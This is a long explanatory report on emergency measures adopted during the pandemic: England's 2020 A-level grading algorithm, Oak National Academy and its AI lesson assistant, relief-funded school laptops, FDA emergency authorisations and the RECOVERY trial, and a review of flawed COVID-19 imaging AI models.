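1. They worked out what percentage of the school's pupils had achieved each grade or better in 2017, 2018 and 2019.
2. They sorted pupils nationally into ten groups by their average GCSE score, and recorded how often each group reached each A-level grade in the subject.
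3. They used this national table to estimate what the school's past pupils, and then its 2020 pupils, would have achieved if they had done as well as pupils elsewhere with similar GCSEs.
4. They raised or lowered the school's past results by the difference between the two estimates.
5. They dealt out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking, from the top down.
6. They placed all pupils on one national scale and moved the grade boundaries so that national results came out close to the expected total. Pupils nearest a boundary were the first to change grade.

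The calculation up to step 4 fits in one line:

*P* = *c* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

For a given school, subject and grade, *P* is the percentage of 2020 pupils who should receive that grade or better, and *c* is the percentage of the school's past pupils who did. The percentages predicted by the national table are *p* for the past pupils and *q* for the 2020 pupils. The share of pupils with usable GCSE records is calculated for each of these two groups, and *r* is the lower share. If no pupil has a record, *r* is 0 and the school's 2020 results match its past results.

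The formula does not include teachers' predicted grades. For most pupils, the only information the exam boards used from teachers was their ranking of pupils.

Small classes were the exception, because percentages based on a handful of pupils mean little. Ofqual measured class size as *H* = 2 ÷ (1/*n* + 1/*m*), where *n* is the number of pupils in 2020 and *m* the total over the earlier years used in the calculation. If *H* was below 5, pupils received their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, they received the model's grades. In between, the exam boards blended the two, giving the teachers' grades a weight of (15 − *H*) ÷ 10. For a class of 8 at a school that had entered 24 pupils over the previous three years, *H* was 12, so the teachers' grades had a weight of 30 per cent. A school that entered the same number of pupils every year received its teachers' grades if that number was three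 or fewer, and the model's grades if it was ten or more.

### Four strong pupils at a weak school

Suppose 20 pupils take an A level at a school with poor past results. Four of them have GCSE scores in the top tenth nationally and 16 are in the sixth group from the top. Over the previous three years the school entered 60 pupils, six from the top tenth and 54 from the sixth group. All the pupils have GCSE records, so *r* is 1, and the class is large enough for the model alone to determine the grades. The expected percentages below come from the national table in Ofqual's worked example, in which 78.6 per cent of pupils from the top tenth got an A or better.

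| Grade or better | Past results (*c*) | Expected of past pupils (*p*) | Expected of 2020 pupils (*q*) | Result (*P*) | Pupils out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 3.8% | 7.4% | 3.6% | 1 |
| A | 3.3% | 11.3% | 18.8% | 10.8% | 2 |
| B | 15.0% | 24.5% | 32.3% | 22.8% | 5 |
| C | 40.0% | 51.1% | 56.4% | 45.3% | 9 |

The teacher ranks the four strong pupils at the top and predicts two A*s and two As. They receive an A*, an A and two Bs, so three of them lose a grade. The formula partly adjusts for the school having more strong pupils than before, since the school's past results alone would have produced no A*. But it assumes that this year's pupils will fall short of the national pattern by as much as earlier pupils did. If the same 20 pupils had gone to a school whose past results matched the national pattern, the top four would have received an A* and three As.

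If 5 per cent of the school's past pupils failed, the calculation allows only 19 passes in a class of 20, and the pupil ranked last fails whatever the teacher predicted.

A pupil's own GCSE results affected the grades their school had to share out, but did not decide which of those grades the pupil received. Schools also got no credit for an improving trend. Ofqual had found that only 0.8 per cent of schools improved their GCSE results by more than the national average in both 2015 and 2016, so past improvement was a poor guide. The decision was sound on average, but it disadvantaged pupils at schools that really had improved.

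### Who lost grades and who gained

The model lowered 39.1 per cent of the teachers' A-level grades, or about 281,000. It left 58.7 per cent unchanged and raised 2.2 per cent. Most of the reductions were by one grade, but 3.5 per cent of all grades, about 25,000, fell by two or more. Given how optimistic the teachers had been, many of the lowered grades were probably what the pupils would have got in an exam, but nobody can tell which ones.

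The model met the standard ministers had set. The share of entries graded A or above was 27.6 per cent, up 2.4 points on 2019. Teachers' grades would have raised it by 12.5 points. Among pupils taking three A levels, 3.5 per cent got three As, compared with 3.6 per cent the year before.

Much of the rise came from small classes. In Latin, 72 per cent of schools had so few pupils that they kept their teachers' grades, and the share of pupils with an A or better was 19.7 percentage points above what their GCSEs predicted. In maths, where only 9 per cent of schools had such small classes, it was 0.4 points above. Ofqual could have offset this by marking larger classes down further, but decided this would be unfair to their pupils. The small-class rule therefore did not lower grades in larger classes, though pupils there had to compete with others who had gained from it.

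At private schools the share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 points, from 43.9 to 48.6 per cent. It rose by 2.0 points at comprehensives and by 0.3 at sixth-form and further-education colleges. In proportion, the shares at private schools and comprehensives both grew by about a tenth. Colleges did worst, which could be because they tend to teach large classes, but Ofqual's figures by type of school don't separate the effect of class size from other differences.

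### What Ofqual's accuracy test left out

Ofqual tested the model by using it to predict the 2019 grades from earlier years' results, then comparing each prediction with the pupil's actual grade. The prediction was exactly right for 68 per cent of pupils in history, 61 per cent in maths, 50 per cent in French and 27 per cent in Italian. Among schools with at least ten pupils in a subject, more than 90 per cent of predictions were within one grade in 51 of the 55 A levels. Ofqual pointed out that, in normal marking, a pupil's chance of getting the "right" grade from an examiner is in a similar range.

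The test had a serious weakness. Teachers had not ranked their pupils in 2019, so Ofqual used the order of the pupils' actual exam marks, a perfect ranking that no teacher could have supplied in 2020. Ofqual acknowledged that its accuracy figures assume a correct ranking, so true accuracy for large classes was probably lower. For small classes it may have been higher, because the test did not include the small-class rule.

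Even with a perfect ranking, 3.9 per cent of maths pupils, about 3,300 people, would have received a result at least two grades away from the one they earned.

Ofqual also checked whether the process had widened the gaps between boys and girls, ethnic groups, or richer and poorer pupils, and found no evidence that it had. But the check compared each group with the same group in earlier years. It could not detect unfairness to a strong pupil at a weak school, because errors in individual grades could cancel out within a group.

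### Withdrawn in four days

There were warnings about the model. Cambridge Assessment, which runs the exam board OCR, submitted the model that Ofqual chose and later raised concerns about it, according to The Key's *Exam board ‘proposed algorithm – then raised concerns’*. Ofqual wrote that the risk of unfairness was "significant" and that marking many pupils too low would do more damage than marking them too high. Scotland's government dropped a similar model on 11 August, a week after pupils there received their results.

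Ofqual presented a broad outline of its grading method on 21 July, according to *Comparing the awarded grades in June 2020 with other calculations* (2020), a guide from ASCL, the school leaders' association. It published the full technical report only on 13 August, the day A-level pupils got their grades, so independent statisticians could not check the finished analysis before it affected anyone. The statistics watchdog, the Office for Statistics Regulation (2020), did not step in. It had stated on 12 August that regulating how public bodies use models in their operations was not its role.

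On results day the BBC's Northern Ireland website ran the headline "Dreams ruined by an algorithm", as the watchdog later recalled in *The exams algorithm story is about more than just exams*. The next day the Royal Statistical Society (2020) asked for a review of the models used across the UK. Pupils protested in central London. On 17 August, four days after results day, the government and Ofqual dropped the model. Each pupil received the teacher's grade or the calculated grade, whichever was higher, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). GCSE results were due on 20 August, so they were never based on the model alone.

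Under the new rule, at least 37.7 per cent of A-level grades in England were an A or A*, about one and a half times the 2019 share. The government cancelled exams again in 2021 and teachers set the grades. The share across the UK rose to nearly 45 per cent that year, and did not return to near its 2019 level until 2023.

Pupils at schools with weaker past results and pupils with lower GCSE scores gained most from teachers' grades, according to Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*. Ofqual thinks this was probably because they had more room to move up. Some schools had lowered their predictions to match their past results, because Ofqual had told them which years the model would use. Once teachers' grades counted, these schools' pupils were at a disadvantage against pupils whose schools had not lowered their predictions.

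### Could any method have been fair?

Ofqual argued in its defence that any method would give some pupils a higher or lower grade than they would have achieved in an exam. This is true, because no calculation can recover the result of an exam that nobody sat. The switch to teachers' grades was instead unfair to pupils whose schools had graded strictly and to people who had taken real exams in 2019.

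But the defence doesn't settle how many errors to accept in each direction, or who should bear them. The ministers' target largely decided the first question. If national results must stay level and teachers are optimistic, some pupils must get lower grades than their teachers estimated. The model then put much of the burden on good pupils in large classes at schools with poor records, who could do nothing about their school's past. Exams also produce disappointing results, but those are based on the pupil's own answers.

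Ofqual could have met its target more loosely. Ministers could have let the share of grades at A or above rise by, say, five percentage points for one year and used that increase to reverse the most doubtful reductions. That would still have been unfair to some people, though probably to fewer than either the model or its replacement.

The formula used for England's 2020 grades was simple enough for a school to check with a spreadsheet, unlike machine learning, in which a computer finds its own patterns in data and even its makers may struggle to explain a result. Pupils were still unhappy when they knew exactly why they had been marked down. Sharon Witherspoon of the Royal Statistical Society said that a lack of transparency had caused thousands of students significant distress, according to The Independent's *A-level exam chaos*. Earlier publication would have helped critics find the problem,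 but public bodies that publish how their AI systems work should not expect this alone to win people's trust.

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *OSR publish review of the approach to developing statistical models to award 2020 exam results* raises the concern that public bodies will now avoid statistical models for fear of a backlash. That would be the wrong conclusion, since the model was fairly good at estimating how many As a school's pupils would have earned. It was much worse at deciding which grade a particular 18-year-old should have, and the exam boards used it for both.

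### What a workable appeal needed

Pupils could not appeal to an exam board themselves, but their school could. The main grounds were that somebody had used the wrong data or, after a late change, that the school's earlier year groups were a poor guide to the 2020 year group. Just before results day, the education secretary promised that pupils could also use their mock exam results. Ofqual published rules for this on 15 August and withdrew them within hours.

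Normal appeals were impossible because too many grades had been lowered. Reviewing each of the 281,000 lowered grades for half an hour would have taken about 950 people four weeks of full-time work, and universities needed answers sooner. Reviewing only the 25,000 that fell by two or more grades would have taken about 85 people the same four weeks, but it would have missed pupils who lost a university place because of a one-grade drop.

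Ofqual's own data offered a better filter. The exam boards already had each pupil's GCSE scores, teacher's grade and calculated grade, so they could have listed every pupil whose calculated grade was below both the teacher's grade and the grade that most pupils with similar GCSEs achieve. In the invented class, the list would have included the pupils ranked third and fourth, who each received a B although nearly four in five pupils with GCSEs like theirs get an A or better. Ofqual had the results about a week before publication, which was enough time to produce the list but probably not to review every case on it. A trial run on 2019 data in June would have shown how many reviewers Ofqual needed.

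Reviewers would also have needed evidence about each pupil. Teachers told Ofqual that mock exams were by far their strongest evidence, although schools differ in how they set and mark them. Pupils would have needed to see the grade their teacher gave them and their place in the ranking. Ofqual had told schools not to share these before submission, so that families could not put pressure on teachers, but that reason no longer applied by results day.

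Finally, a successful appeal had to raise one pupil's grade without lowering another's. If a school's total number of A grades had stayed fixed, moving one pupil up to an A would have pushed another down to a B and given that pupil a reason to complain. Ministers would therefore have had to accept in advance that appeals would raise national results slightly. The only other fallback was an autumn exam, which came too late for a university place in September.

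## What stayed after schools reopened

England's government dropped its grading model four days after pupils received their A-level results, but it kept Oak National Academy, a bank of online lessons that teachers had put together that spring. Oak is now a public body with lessons for the whole national curriculum and an AI tool for planning more. American schools were left with laptops and software subscriptions they had bought in a hurry, and several Gulf states went back to online lessons when attacks began in 2026. Oak is the best documented of the three, because its critics took the government to court and researchers ran a randomised trial of its AI tool.

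### From two weeks' work to a public body

More than 40 teachers built Oak in under two weeks, according to FE News' *Oak National Academy*. It opened on 20 April 2020, a month after England's schools closed, with daily video lessons that schools could set for their pupils. By four o'clock that afternoon, pupils had opened over a quarter of a million lessons.

Tes reports that the Department for Education gave Oak £500,000 to launch and soon added £4.3 million for 10,000 lessons, or about £430 each. The department's *How we've supported the education sector during the pandemic* (2021) puts the total at £4.84 million. The department awarded the second grant without a tender. That was defensible, because tenders take months and nobody knew whether schools would have to close again that winter. But it left the department with no rival offer to compare with Oak's.

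In September 2022 the Department for Education turned Oak into an arm's-length body, a publicly funded organisation with its own board. Schools were open by then, so Oak needed a new purpose. According to the department's *Independent Review of Oak National Academy* (2025), the business case was that many schools planned their curriculum poorly and teachers spent too long searching for good materials or writing their own. Oak would supply free, optional lessons for ordinary classrooms and be ready in case schools had to teach remotely again.

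The department then neglected Oak's standby role. Its guidance on remote education mentioned Oak only as something schools could use "if preferred", and its emergency-planning guidance did not mention Oak. Use still rose during strikes and extreme weather, so some teachers found Oak anyway. The reviewers asked the department to tell schools plainly that it funds Oak to provide this standby service.

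The permanent Oak costs far more than the emergency one did. BESA's *Update on Oak National Academy* (2026) puts the bill at more than £53 million over three years, about eleven times the £4.84 million of 2020. That is nearly £18 million a year, or about 9 per cent of the £190–200 million that the Department for Education's *Market Impact Assessment* (2025) gives as the yearly value of the commercial market in teaching materials. The £53 million figure comes from a press release by the trade bodies that are suing the government and want Oak's funding cut. The reviewers, however, thought Oak was already lean and recommended spending slightly more.

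### Use grew only after Oak replaced the pandemic lessons

Oak counts teachers who have used its products directly in the previous six months. The table combines figures from the market assessment and from ImpactEd's *Oak National Academy Evaluation Report (2024-2025)* (2025), which Oak commissioned.

| Six months or so ending | Teachers using Oak directly | What Oak offered |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 58,000–63,000 | Pandemic lessons |
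| March 2023 | 60,000–64,000 | Pandemic lessons, about a third of them withdrawn |
| July 2024 | About 100,000 | Many new lessons in the main subjects |
| February 2025 | 182,775 | All new lessons in the main subjects, plus the AI tool |
| July 2025 | 196,143 | New lessons in ten more subjects |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because Oak improved its tracking in the last year, which cut the count for the first half of 2024 to about 83,000. With either method, use stayed flat until January 2024 and rose steeply as the new lessons appeared.

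The lessons of 2020 suited a child alone at a screen, and teachers had less use for them once they were back in the classroom. In a government survey, 41 per cent of teachers said they had used Oak less in 2023–24 than the year before, and 27 per cent said they had used it more. Some managers discouraged its use, calling it "lazy" or only for emergencies. The reviewers called this reputation a "pandemic legacy" and recommended dropping "National Academy" from the name. They also met the "shy Oak user", a school leader who praised the lessons in writing after a meeting but not in front of colleagues. By 2025 this reputation was fading. Among teachers who did not use Oak, 15 per cent said one reason was that it was only for emergencies, down from 26 per cent the year before.

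How widely teachers use Oak depends on what counts as use. The department calculates that Oak's 182,775 users in early 2025 were more than a third of England's teachers, but that figure includes anyone who downloaded even one worksheet. A government survey found that only 12 per cent of teachers had used Oak to plan lessons in 2023–24, before most of the new lessons came out, while 82 per cent had used materials they had made themselves. In a typical week of 2024–25, 54,100 teachers and 32,400 pupils used the website.

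### Hours saved, and learning nobody has measured

Oak has commissioned an evaluation from ImpactEd every year since 2020, so it has been studied more than most emergency products. For 2024–25, ImpactEd surveyed 1,032 people, 69 per cent of them Oak users. Two thirds of the users said Oak had reduced their workload, and the median saving they reported was four hours a week. Yet users reported spending 13.6 hours a week on planning and preparation, compared with 9.6 for non-users. ImpactEd suggests that teachers with heavy workloads are more likely to turn to Oak, and that adapting its slides takes time. Both explanations are plausible, but because users may have differed from other teachers to begin with, the survey can't show whether Oak saves time. ImpactEd also recruited partly through Oak's own social media and networks, which probably attracted people who liked Oak.

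The evidence on pupils is even thinner. ImpactEd asked teachers what share of their pupils were doing better or worse than expected. In 2022–23, Oak users said 40 per cent of their pupils were exceeding expectations, compared with 29 per cent for non-users. A year later, as Oak was replacing its pandemic lessons with ones made for the classroom, the two groups gave much the same answers. It would be odd for the difference to disappear then if the measure tracked learning, and because it rests on teachers' impressions of their own pupils, it is weak evidence either way. The independent reviewers concluded that they could not fully assess Oak's effect on pupils. They noted, fairly, that teachers mix Oak's lessons with other materials, and that the same results for less work would still be a benefit.

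The best evidence concerns Aila, an AI lesson assistant that Oak launched in September 2024, after the pandemic. A teacher describes the lesson in a chat, and the software looks up similar lessons in Oak's bank to help a commercial language model draft a plan and materials. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4o when the government published *Aila (Oak's AI Lesson Assistant)*, Oak National Academy's entry in the government's register of algorithms. By October 2025, about 42,000 teachers had used Aila to make and download some 192,000 resources, an average of four to five each.

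The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* gives the results of a trial that the National Foundation for Educational Research ran in 86 schools that autumn. The trial randomly assigned teachers of 7- to 11-year-olds to use Aila for ten weeks or to avoid it. Both groups could use other AI tools, so the trial measured what Aila added to whatever teachers already had, which is what a government paying for it needs to know.

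Teachers with Aila spent about 2.5 hours a week preparing lessons, roughly 49 minutes less than teachers without it. Independent teachers judged the Aila group's materials to be no worse than the other group's. New teachers and those less sure of their subject gained most.

This result casts doubt on the survey's figure of four hours, which is more than the trial's comparison teachers spent on preparation altogether. The two studies covered different teachers and may have counted different tasks, and the survey asked about all of Oak's materials, but these differences seem unlikely to fully explain such a wide gap.

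The time savings in the trial are hard to explain because teachers used Aila for only about 7 per cent of their lessons. If a teacher gave 25 lessons a week, Aila would have helped with fewer than two of them and saved 28 minutes on each, although the average lesson in the comparison group took only 8 minutes to prepare. That is possible if teachers reserved Aila for the few lessons they had to plan from scratch. But the hours came from teachers' own diaries, and teachers who knew they were testing a time-saving tool may have recorded less time than they spent. The savings were larger among teachers who used Aila more, which supports the first explanation but doesn't settle the matter, since keen users may also have been more likely to underestimate their hours.

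Use of Aila fell over the ten weeks, and many teachers preferred other AI tools. An earlier trial by the same foundation found that science teachers using ChatGPT saved 31 per cent of their preparation time, compared with 24 per cent for teachers using Aila. The two trials covered different subjects and age groups, so they don't show that ChatGPT is better, but it remains unclear whether the state needs its own tool.

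The Aila trial had a grant of about £434,000, less than 1 per cent of the £53 million that opponents say Oak cost over three years. The department could have afforded a similar trial of the lesson bank, ideally one measuring pupils' test scores. Oak released new subjects gradually, so it could have drawn lots to decide which schools received each one a term early.

### Four years in court

The British Educational Suppliers Association, the Publishers Association and the Society of Authors began legal action in November 2022, two months after Oak National Academy became a public body. They argued that the change was irrational and an unlawful subsidy, and that it posed an "existential risk" to their industry. Schools Week's *Oak National Academy judicial review put on hold* reports that a trial was due in 2024, but the two sides paused the case for talks. Schools Week's *Oak National Academy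 judicial review restarts as talks fail* reports that the claimants met a "wall of silence". The case resumed on 30 September 2025.

On 24 February 2026 the High Court let the claimants add a third argument, that the department had failed to consult properly before its 2022 decision. It also agreed to hear evidence from the National Education Union, which fears that ready-made lessons weaken teachers' independence. The main hearing came that November. Whittaker (2026) reports in *Publishers 'misled' over DfE's rationale for Oak quango* that the claimants told the court the government had misled companies about its reasons for making Oak a public body. Oak had kept growing throughout. If the claimants win, a judge will have to decide what to do about a four-year-old decision that teachers in thousands of schools now rely on.

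The market evidence is mixed. Commercial sales in Britain shrank between 2021 and 2023, but teachers' use of Oak was flat in 2022 and 2023, so Oak can hardly have been the main cause. In the government survey, 35 per cent of teachers said they were using more paid-for materials than the year before and 13 per cent said fewer. However, several publishers told the department that they had cancelled or moved investment because they expected a free state competitor to take their customers. Oak could deter investment in this way even if few teachers used it. The department accepted that Oak had probably reduced investment, called the overall effect modest and expected it to grow. The department was also the defendant in the case, and it had excluded market effects from the independent review and assessed them itself.

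A second dispute stems more directly from the emergency. During the pandemic, publishers provided Oak with copyrighted materials. The Publishers Association now claims that Oak used them to develop Aila without permission, and has demanded that Oak suspend the tool until it can show that Aila works without them. *Row over claim Oak used copyrighted content to build AI tool* (Kenney, 2026) reports Oak's reply that the association had not identified any specific material. The independent reviewers had praised Aila for drawing only on Oak's own lessons, but that answers the complaint only if those lessons contain none of the publishers' material. Public bodies that accept data or software as a favour during a crisis should keep a written record of who lent what and for which purpose. Such a record, made in 2020, would have settled this question quickly.

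### American laptops after the relief money

In the United States, the federal relief that paid for academic recovery also paid for emergency technology, and it ran out in 2024. Districts spent the technology money on laptops, learning platforms and software subscriptions. Congress did not ask for detailed reports on this spending, so nobody can say which purchases helped pupils.

One-off money is a poor way to fund things that wear out or need renewing. Suppose a district of 10,000 pupils spent $3 million of relief money in 2021 on a $300 laptop for each child, and also took out subscriptions at $40 per pupil a year. If the laptops last four years, they all need replacing in 2025, a year after the grant ended. Replacing the laptops and renewing the subscriptions costs an average of $1.15 million a year, which was never in the district's budget. The district can cut something else, let the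 laptops age or stop giving one to every child. By then teachers may have built their lessons and tests around the devices, so the choice is harder than it would have been in 2021.

Moves to limit screens in class followed in 2025 and 2026. Test scores from remote schooling are weak evidence for such limits. They show that a screen is a bad replacement for a school, and many of the pupils who stayed in class may have had laptops too. The scores don't measure whether using a laptop with a teacher in the room helps or harms pupils. Districts could have tested this when they handed out the devices, by giving them to some year groups first.

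### Schools closed again in 2026

After attacks began on 28 February 2026, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Bahrain and Kuwait moved lessons online within days. The UAE did so again in May. In 2020, Oak National Academy opened a month after England's schools closed, and São Paulo needed five weeks before its remote lessons counted as school days. The Gulf states were probably quicker because their schools still had the platforms and accounts, and their teachers had taught remotely before. These are also rich countries, where few families lack an internet connection.

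Pakistan closed schools in 2026 to save fuel, and many pupils there had no online classes. This was predictable, since few Pakistani households had been able to join remote programmes during the pandemic. Keeping an online platform ready between emergencies would have done little for the households that could not join.

Phone calls still work when a fuel shortage stops the buses, so weekly tutoring calls like Botswana's might have reached more children. Such calls failed in Sierra Leone, so a ministry would have to test them in its own country first. It would also need parents' phone numbers and trained callers before the schools shut.

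The speed of the Gulf switch is good evidence of preparation, but it doesn't show whether pupils learned. São Paulo could measure learning only because it happened to change its tests before its lessons. Countries that expect further closures could plan such a baseline, using a short test that is familiar to pupils and that teachers can give by phone or in class.

### How a temporary tool becomes permanent

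Price is the simplest reason. Nobody has to argue each year for the budget to keep a free product. One supplier told the Department for Education that schools' senior leaders were pushing to cancel subscriptions to its computing materials because Oak's were free. If enough schools cancel, suppliers stop investing and the free product has fewer rivals, which makes it harder to give up later. A free commercial product may also take something other than money from its users, as Edmodo took pupils' data.

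Habit matters too, though less than one might expect. In ImpactEd's survey, 40 per cent of Oak's users had started during the pandemic, but so many other teachers stopped using it that Oak had to rewrite nearly all its material to grow. Staff who learned a tool in a crisis will keep using it if it suits their ordinary work, and a manager can test this by counting how many still use it six months after the crisis ends.

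Organisations find it harder to leave behind what they have stored than what their staff have learned. Oak's bank of lessons gave it a head start in AI over newcomers, and the department now plans to pass the lessons to AI companies to use in their own tools. A benefits office with its case records in one company's system would find it harder still to leave, because moving the records to another system would put live claims at risk.

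The last reason emergency measures stayed is that nobody had to decide by a set date whether to keep them, as with the Dutch court ruling on exam-monitoring software and the online exams that many British universities kept.

When the department made Oak a public body, it promised a review within 24 months, by September 2024. The review began that December, and the department published it a year after the deadline. The delay had no consequences for Oak because its funding did not depend on the result. The review was still useful and made 23 specific recommendations, but it could hardly have ended Oak, since the department had already paid for most of the new lessons.

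Copyright licences had more effect than the review. When Oak became a public body, some of the organisations that had supplied lessons let their licences end, and 34 per cent of Oak's lessons and materials came off the site. Its remaining pandemic lessons for special schools will go when their licence runs out in August 2027, unless the department pays to update them. An expiry date forces a decision whether or not the lessons are good. The special-school lessons may be just what a few thousand children need, and low use is a poor guide to their value because they are meant for so few pupils. An expiry date therefore works best when somebody gathers evidence early enough to renew what is worth keeping.

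By that standard, Aila comes closest to having stayed in use because of evidence. Within about a year of its launch, an outside body tested it fairly against what teachers would have done anyway. But 42,000 teachers already had it by then, and nobody had said in advance how large a saving would justify the cost. The evidence for Oak's lesson bank comes from surveys of people who chose to use it. The American laptops stayed by default, and districts must now decide whether to replace them.

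## Hospitals in the pandemic: fast trials and untested AI tools

Hospitals, like schools, had to adopt new tools in 2020 before anyone knew whether they worked, and they tested drugs far better than software. A British trial showed in under three months that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives among people seriously ill with COVID-19. Researchers published hundreds of papers that year on AI models for reading COVID-19 chest scans, but a review of the best-documented models found none fit for use on patients.

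### Emergency permission for drugs and tests

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires evidence from clinical studies that a new drug is safe and effective before a company can sell it. In a declared emergency, the FDA can instead issue an emergency use authorisation. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* sets out four requirements. The disease must be serious or life-threatening. It must be reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective", which takes less evidence than full approval. Its known and potential benefits must outweigh its known and potential risks, and there must be no adequate, approved and available alternative. For a diagnostic test, the FDA may accept laboratory results alone if no clinical data exist. It can decide within hours or days if it has already seen the company's data.

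When the FDA authorises a product for emergency use, it must make sure, as far as the emergency allows, that patients know the product has only emergency permission and that they may refuse it. It can limit who may give the product and require doctors to report side effects. It must review each authorisation periodically and can revoke one when the evidence changes. If an authorisation lasts more than a year, the FDA must explain in writing what is preventing full approval. These safeguards are useful but weaker than an exit date, because an authorisation normally runs until the emergency declaration ends, which can take years, and nobody has to renew it on the basis of evidence.

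### Hydroxychloroquine, granted and withdrawn

On 28 March 2020 the FDA authorised two old malaria drugs, hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, for COVID-19 patients in hospital. When it later explained why it had changed its mind, the agency listed what it had known at the time (FDA, 2020). Both drugs blocked the virus in laboratory dishes. A brief Chinese report on 100 patients described improvement compared with an unspecified group, and a non-randomised French study of 20 patients found that treatment reduced the amount of virus. The FDA also knew the drugs' side effects well from decades of use.

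The authorisation covered only patients who could not join a clinical trial. That was the right principle, but it did little to limit use in hospitals where no trial was running. By 20 April there were 123 registered trials of the two drugs, many still at an early stage (Congressional Research Service, 2020). Some observers feared that wide prescribing would put patients off trials in which they might get a placebo. Demand also caused shortages for people who took hydroxychloroquine for lupus or arthritis.

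Doctors who used drugs from the national stockpile had to report every serious side effect and what happened to the patient, though the Congressional Research Service noted that it was unclear how anyone was tracking these reports. Doctors who prescribed the same drugs through ordinary pharmacies did not have to report. Even complete reports would have been of limited use, because they covered only patients who took the drugs and so gave no comparison with patients who did not. In the British trial, 27.0 per cent of hydroxychloroquine patients died within 28 days, compared with 25.0 per cent of patients on usual care, according to *Current COVID-19 treatments*, a review of the literature. The trial compared 4,716 patients, enough to rule out all but a very small benefit.

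The FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June, after 79 days. It cited the British trial's result, the failure of later studies to confirm that the drugs cleared the virus, and reports of serious heart problems. Its pharmacologists had also re-examined the early laboratory studies and concluded that the recommended dose would probably never have worked. Optimistic calculations had used the drug's high concentration in lung tissue instead of the relevant figure, the much lower concentration of free drug outside the cells. A dose large enough to fight the virus would have been toxic.

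A closer reading of the early studies could have caught that last error in March, without a trial. The FDA corrected itself in eleven weeks and published its reasons, which is much faster than most public bodies manage. But it could do so partly because hospitals in another country had been collecting the missing evidence.

### How RECOVERY tested drugs on busy wards

The British trial, RECOVERY, began recruiting on 19 March 2020, nine days after its organisers submitted the protocol (the trial plan), according to *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*. It took place in 176 National Health Service (NHS) organisations and at first compared four drugs with usual care.

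The organisers assumed that hospital staff would have almost no time for research, and *Large simple randomized controlled trials* (Buccheri, James and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers kept the work down. Staff trained themselves in about 20 minutes. A doctor explained the trial using a three-page leaflet, then entered a few facts about the patient on a website and ruled out any drug that was unsuitable or out of stock. The website chose at random among the remaining options. Staff treated the patient as they would anyone else and filled in a one-page form when the patient died or went home, or after 28 days. The patient's NHS number let the researchers fill gaps from more than 40 national datasets, even if the patient had moved to another hospital.

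Patients and staff knew who was getting which drug. This could have biased judgements such as how well a patient felt, but it could hardly have affected the main outcome, which was whether a patient was alive after 28 days.

Doctors badly needed to know whether steroids helped. Many guidelines advised against them, yet in some places up to half of patients were getting them. Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021) report results for 6,425 patients, a third of whom got dexamethasone.

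| Breathing support when the patient joined | Died on usual care | Died on dexamethasone | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical ventilation | 41.4% | 29.3% | −12.1 |
| Oxygen only | 26.2% | 23.3% | −2.9 |
| None | 14.0% | 17.8% | +3.8 |
| All patients | 25.7% | 22.9% | −2.8 |

Dexamethasone prevented about one death for every eight patients on ventilators and one for every 34 on oxygen. These figures probably understate the benefit slightly, because the patients given the drug happened to be about a year older on average. Among patients who needed no help with breathing, the death rate was higher with the drug. That difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign of benefit. A hospital that looked only at the overall average would have given the drug to everyone, including the quarter of patients it did not help.

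RECOVERY's organisers announced the result on 16 June, 89 days after recruitment began and one day after the FDA withdrew hydroxychloroquine. By April 2023 the trial had enrolled over 48,000 people and produced 13 results that changed how doctors treated patients, according to Buccheri and colleagues.

Trial size mattered as much as speed. *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19* pooled 28 trials with 10,319 patients. RECOVERY and the World Health Organization's SOLIDARITY trial supplied 6,569 of them. The other 26 averaged about 144 patients each, too few to detect any but a very large effect on deaths. Small trials could still reveal a large harm. In Brazil, 16 of 41 patients on a high dose of chloroquine died within 13 days, compared with 6 of 40 on a low dose.

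### Hundreds of AI models, none fit for use

In early 2020, doctors were short of laboratory tests for the virus, so software that could spot COVID-19 on a chest X-ray or CT scan (a detailed three-dimensional X-ray) would have been valuable. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched for every such model described between January and early October 2020. They found 2,212 papers and judged 415 relevant. They then reviewed in detail the 62 that documented their methods well enough, and found that none of the models was fit for clinical use.

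An earlier version of the review, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), gives detailed counts for 61 papers. The faults fall into a few groups.

In sixteen papers, researchers took their comparison scans from a collection of pneumonia X-rays, not always noticing that the patients were children aged one to five. The COVID-19 patients were adults, so a model could score well just by telling adults from children. On a ward of 200 adults, 40 of them with COVID-19, a model that had learned only this difference would flag all 200, including the 160 without the disease.

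An AI model can appear to detect COVID-19 by using clues outside the lungs. Scans of sick and healthy people often came from different hospitals, with different machines and image formats. Roberts and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed the lungs from the images. A model could still tell, almost perfectly, which collection an image came from, and it could "diagnose" COVID-19 better than chance. Staff also usually X-ray very ill patients from the front because they cannot stand, so a model may learn to recognise the angle of the X-ray instead of how ill the patient is.

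Researchers often merged overlapping public collections of scans, so the same scan could end up in both the training and test sets. A model tested on scans it was trained on will look more accurate than it would on new patients' scans. One paper reported a test as independent even though the test collection contained the images used to build the model.

Forty-seven of the 61 papers tested their models only on data from the same source as the training data. Such tests can overstate how well a model will work at other hospitals. *The Challenges of Deploying Artificial Intelligence Models in a Rapidly Evolving Pandemic* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2020) gives a pre-pandemic example, a model that detected pneumonia on X-rays. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, was 0.93 on data from the hospitals that had supplied its training scans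 and 0.82 on outside data. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

The review's strict criteria excluded 258 papers, mainly because they left out details that another team would need to repeat the work, and Roberts and colleagues accept that some of these were good papers in leading journals. A faulty model can also harm patients only if a hospital uses it, and most of these models probably never left the laboratory. Luccioni, Bullock and colleagues (2020), in *Considerations, Good Practices, Risks and Pitfalls in Developing AI Solutions Against COVID-19*, found that most imaging papers had no plan for fitting the model into hospital work, though a few systems were already in use. The main harm was that experts spent thousands of hours on unusable tools.

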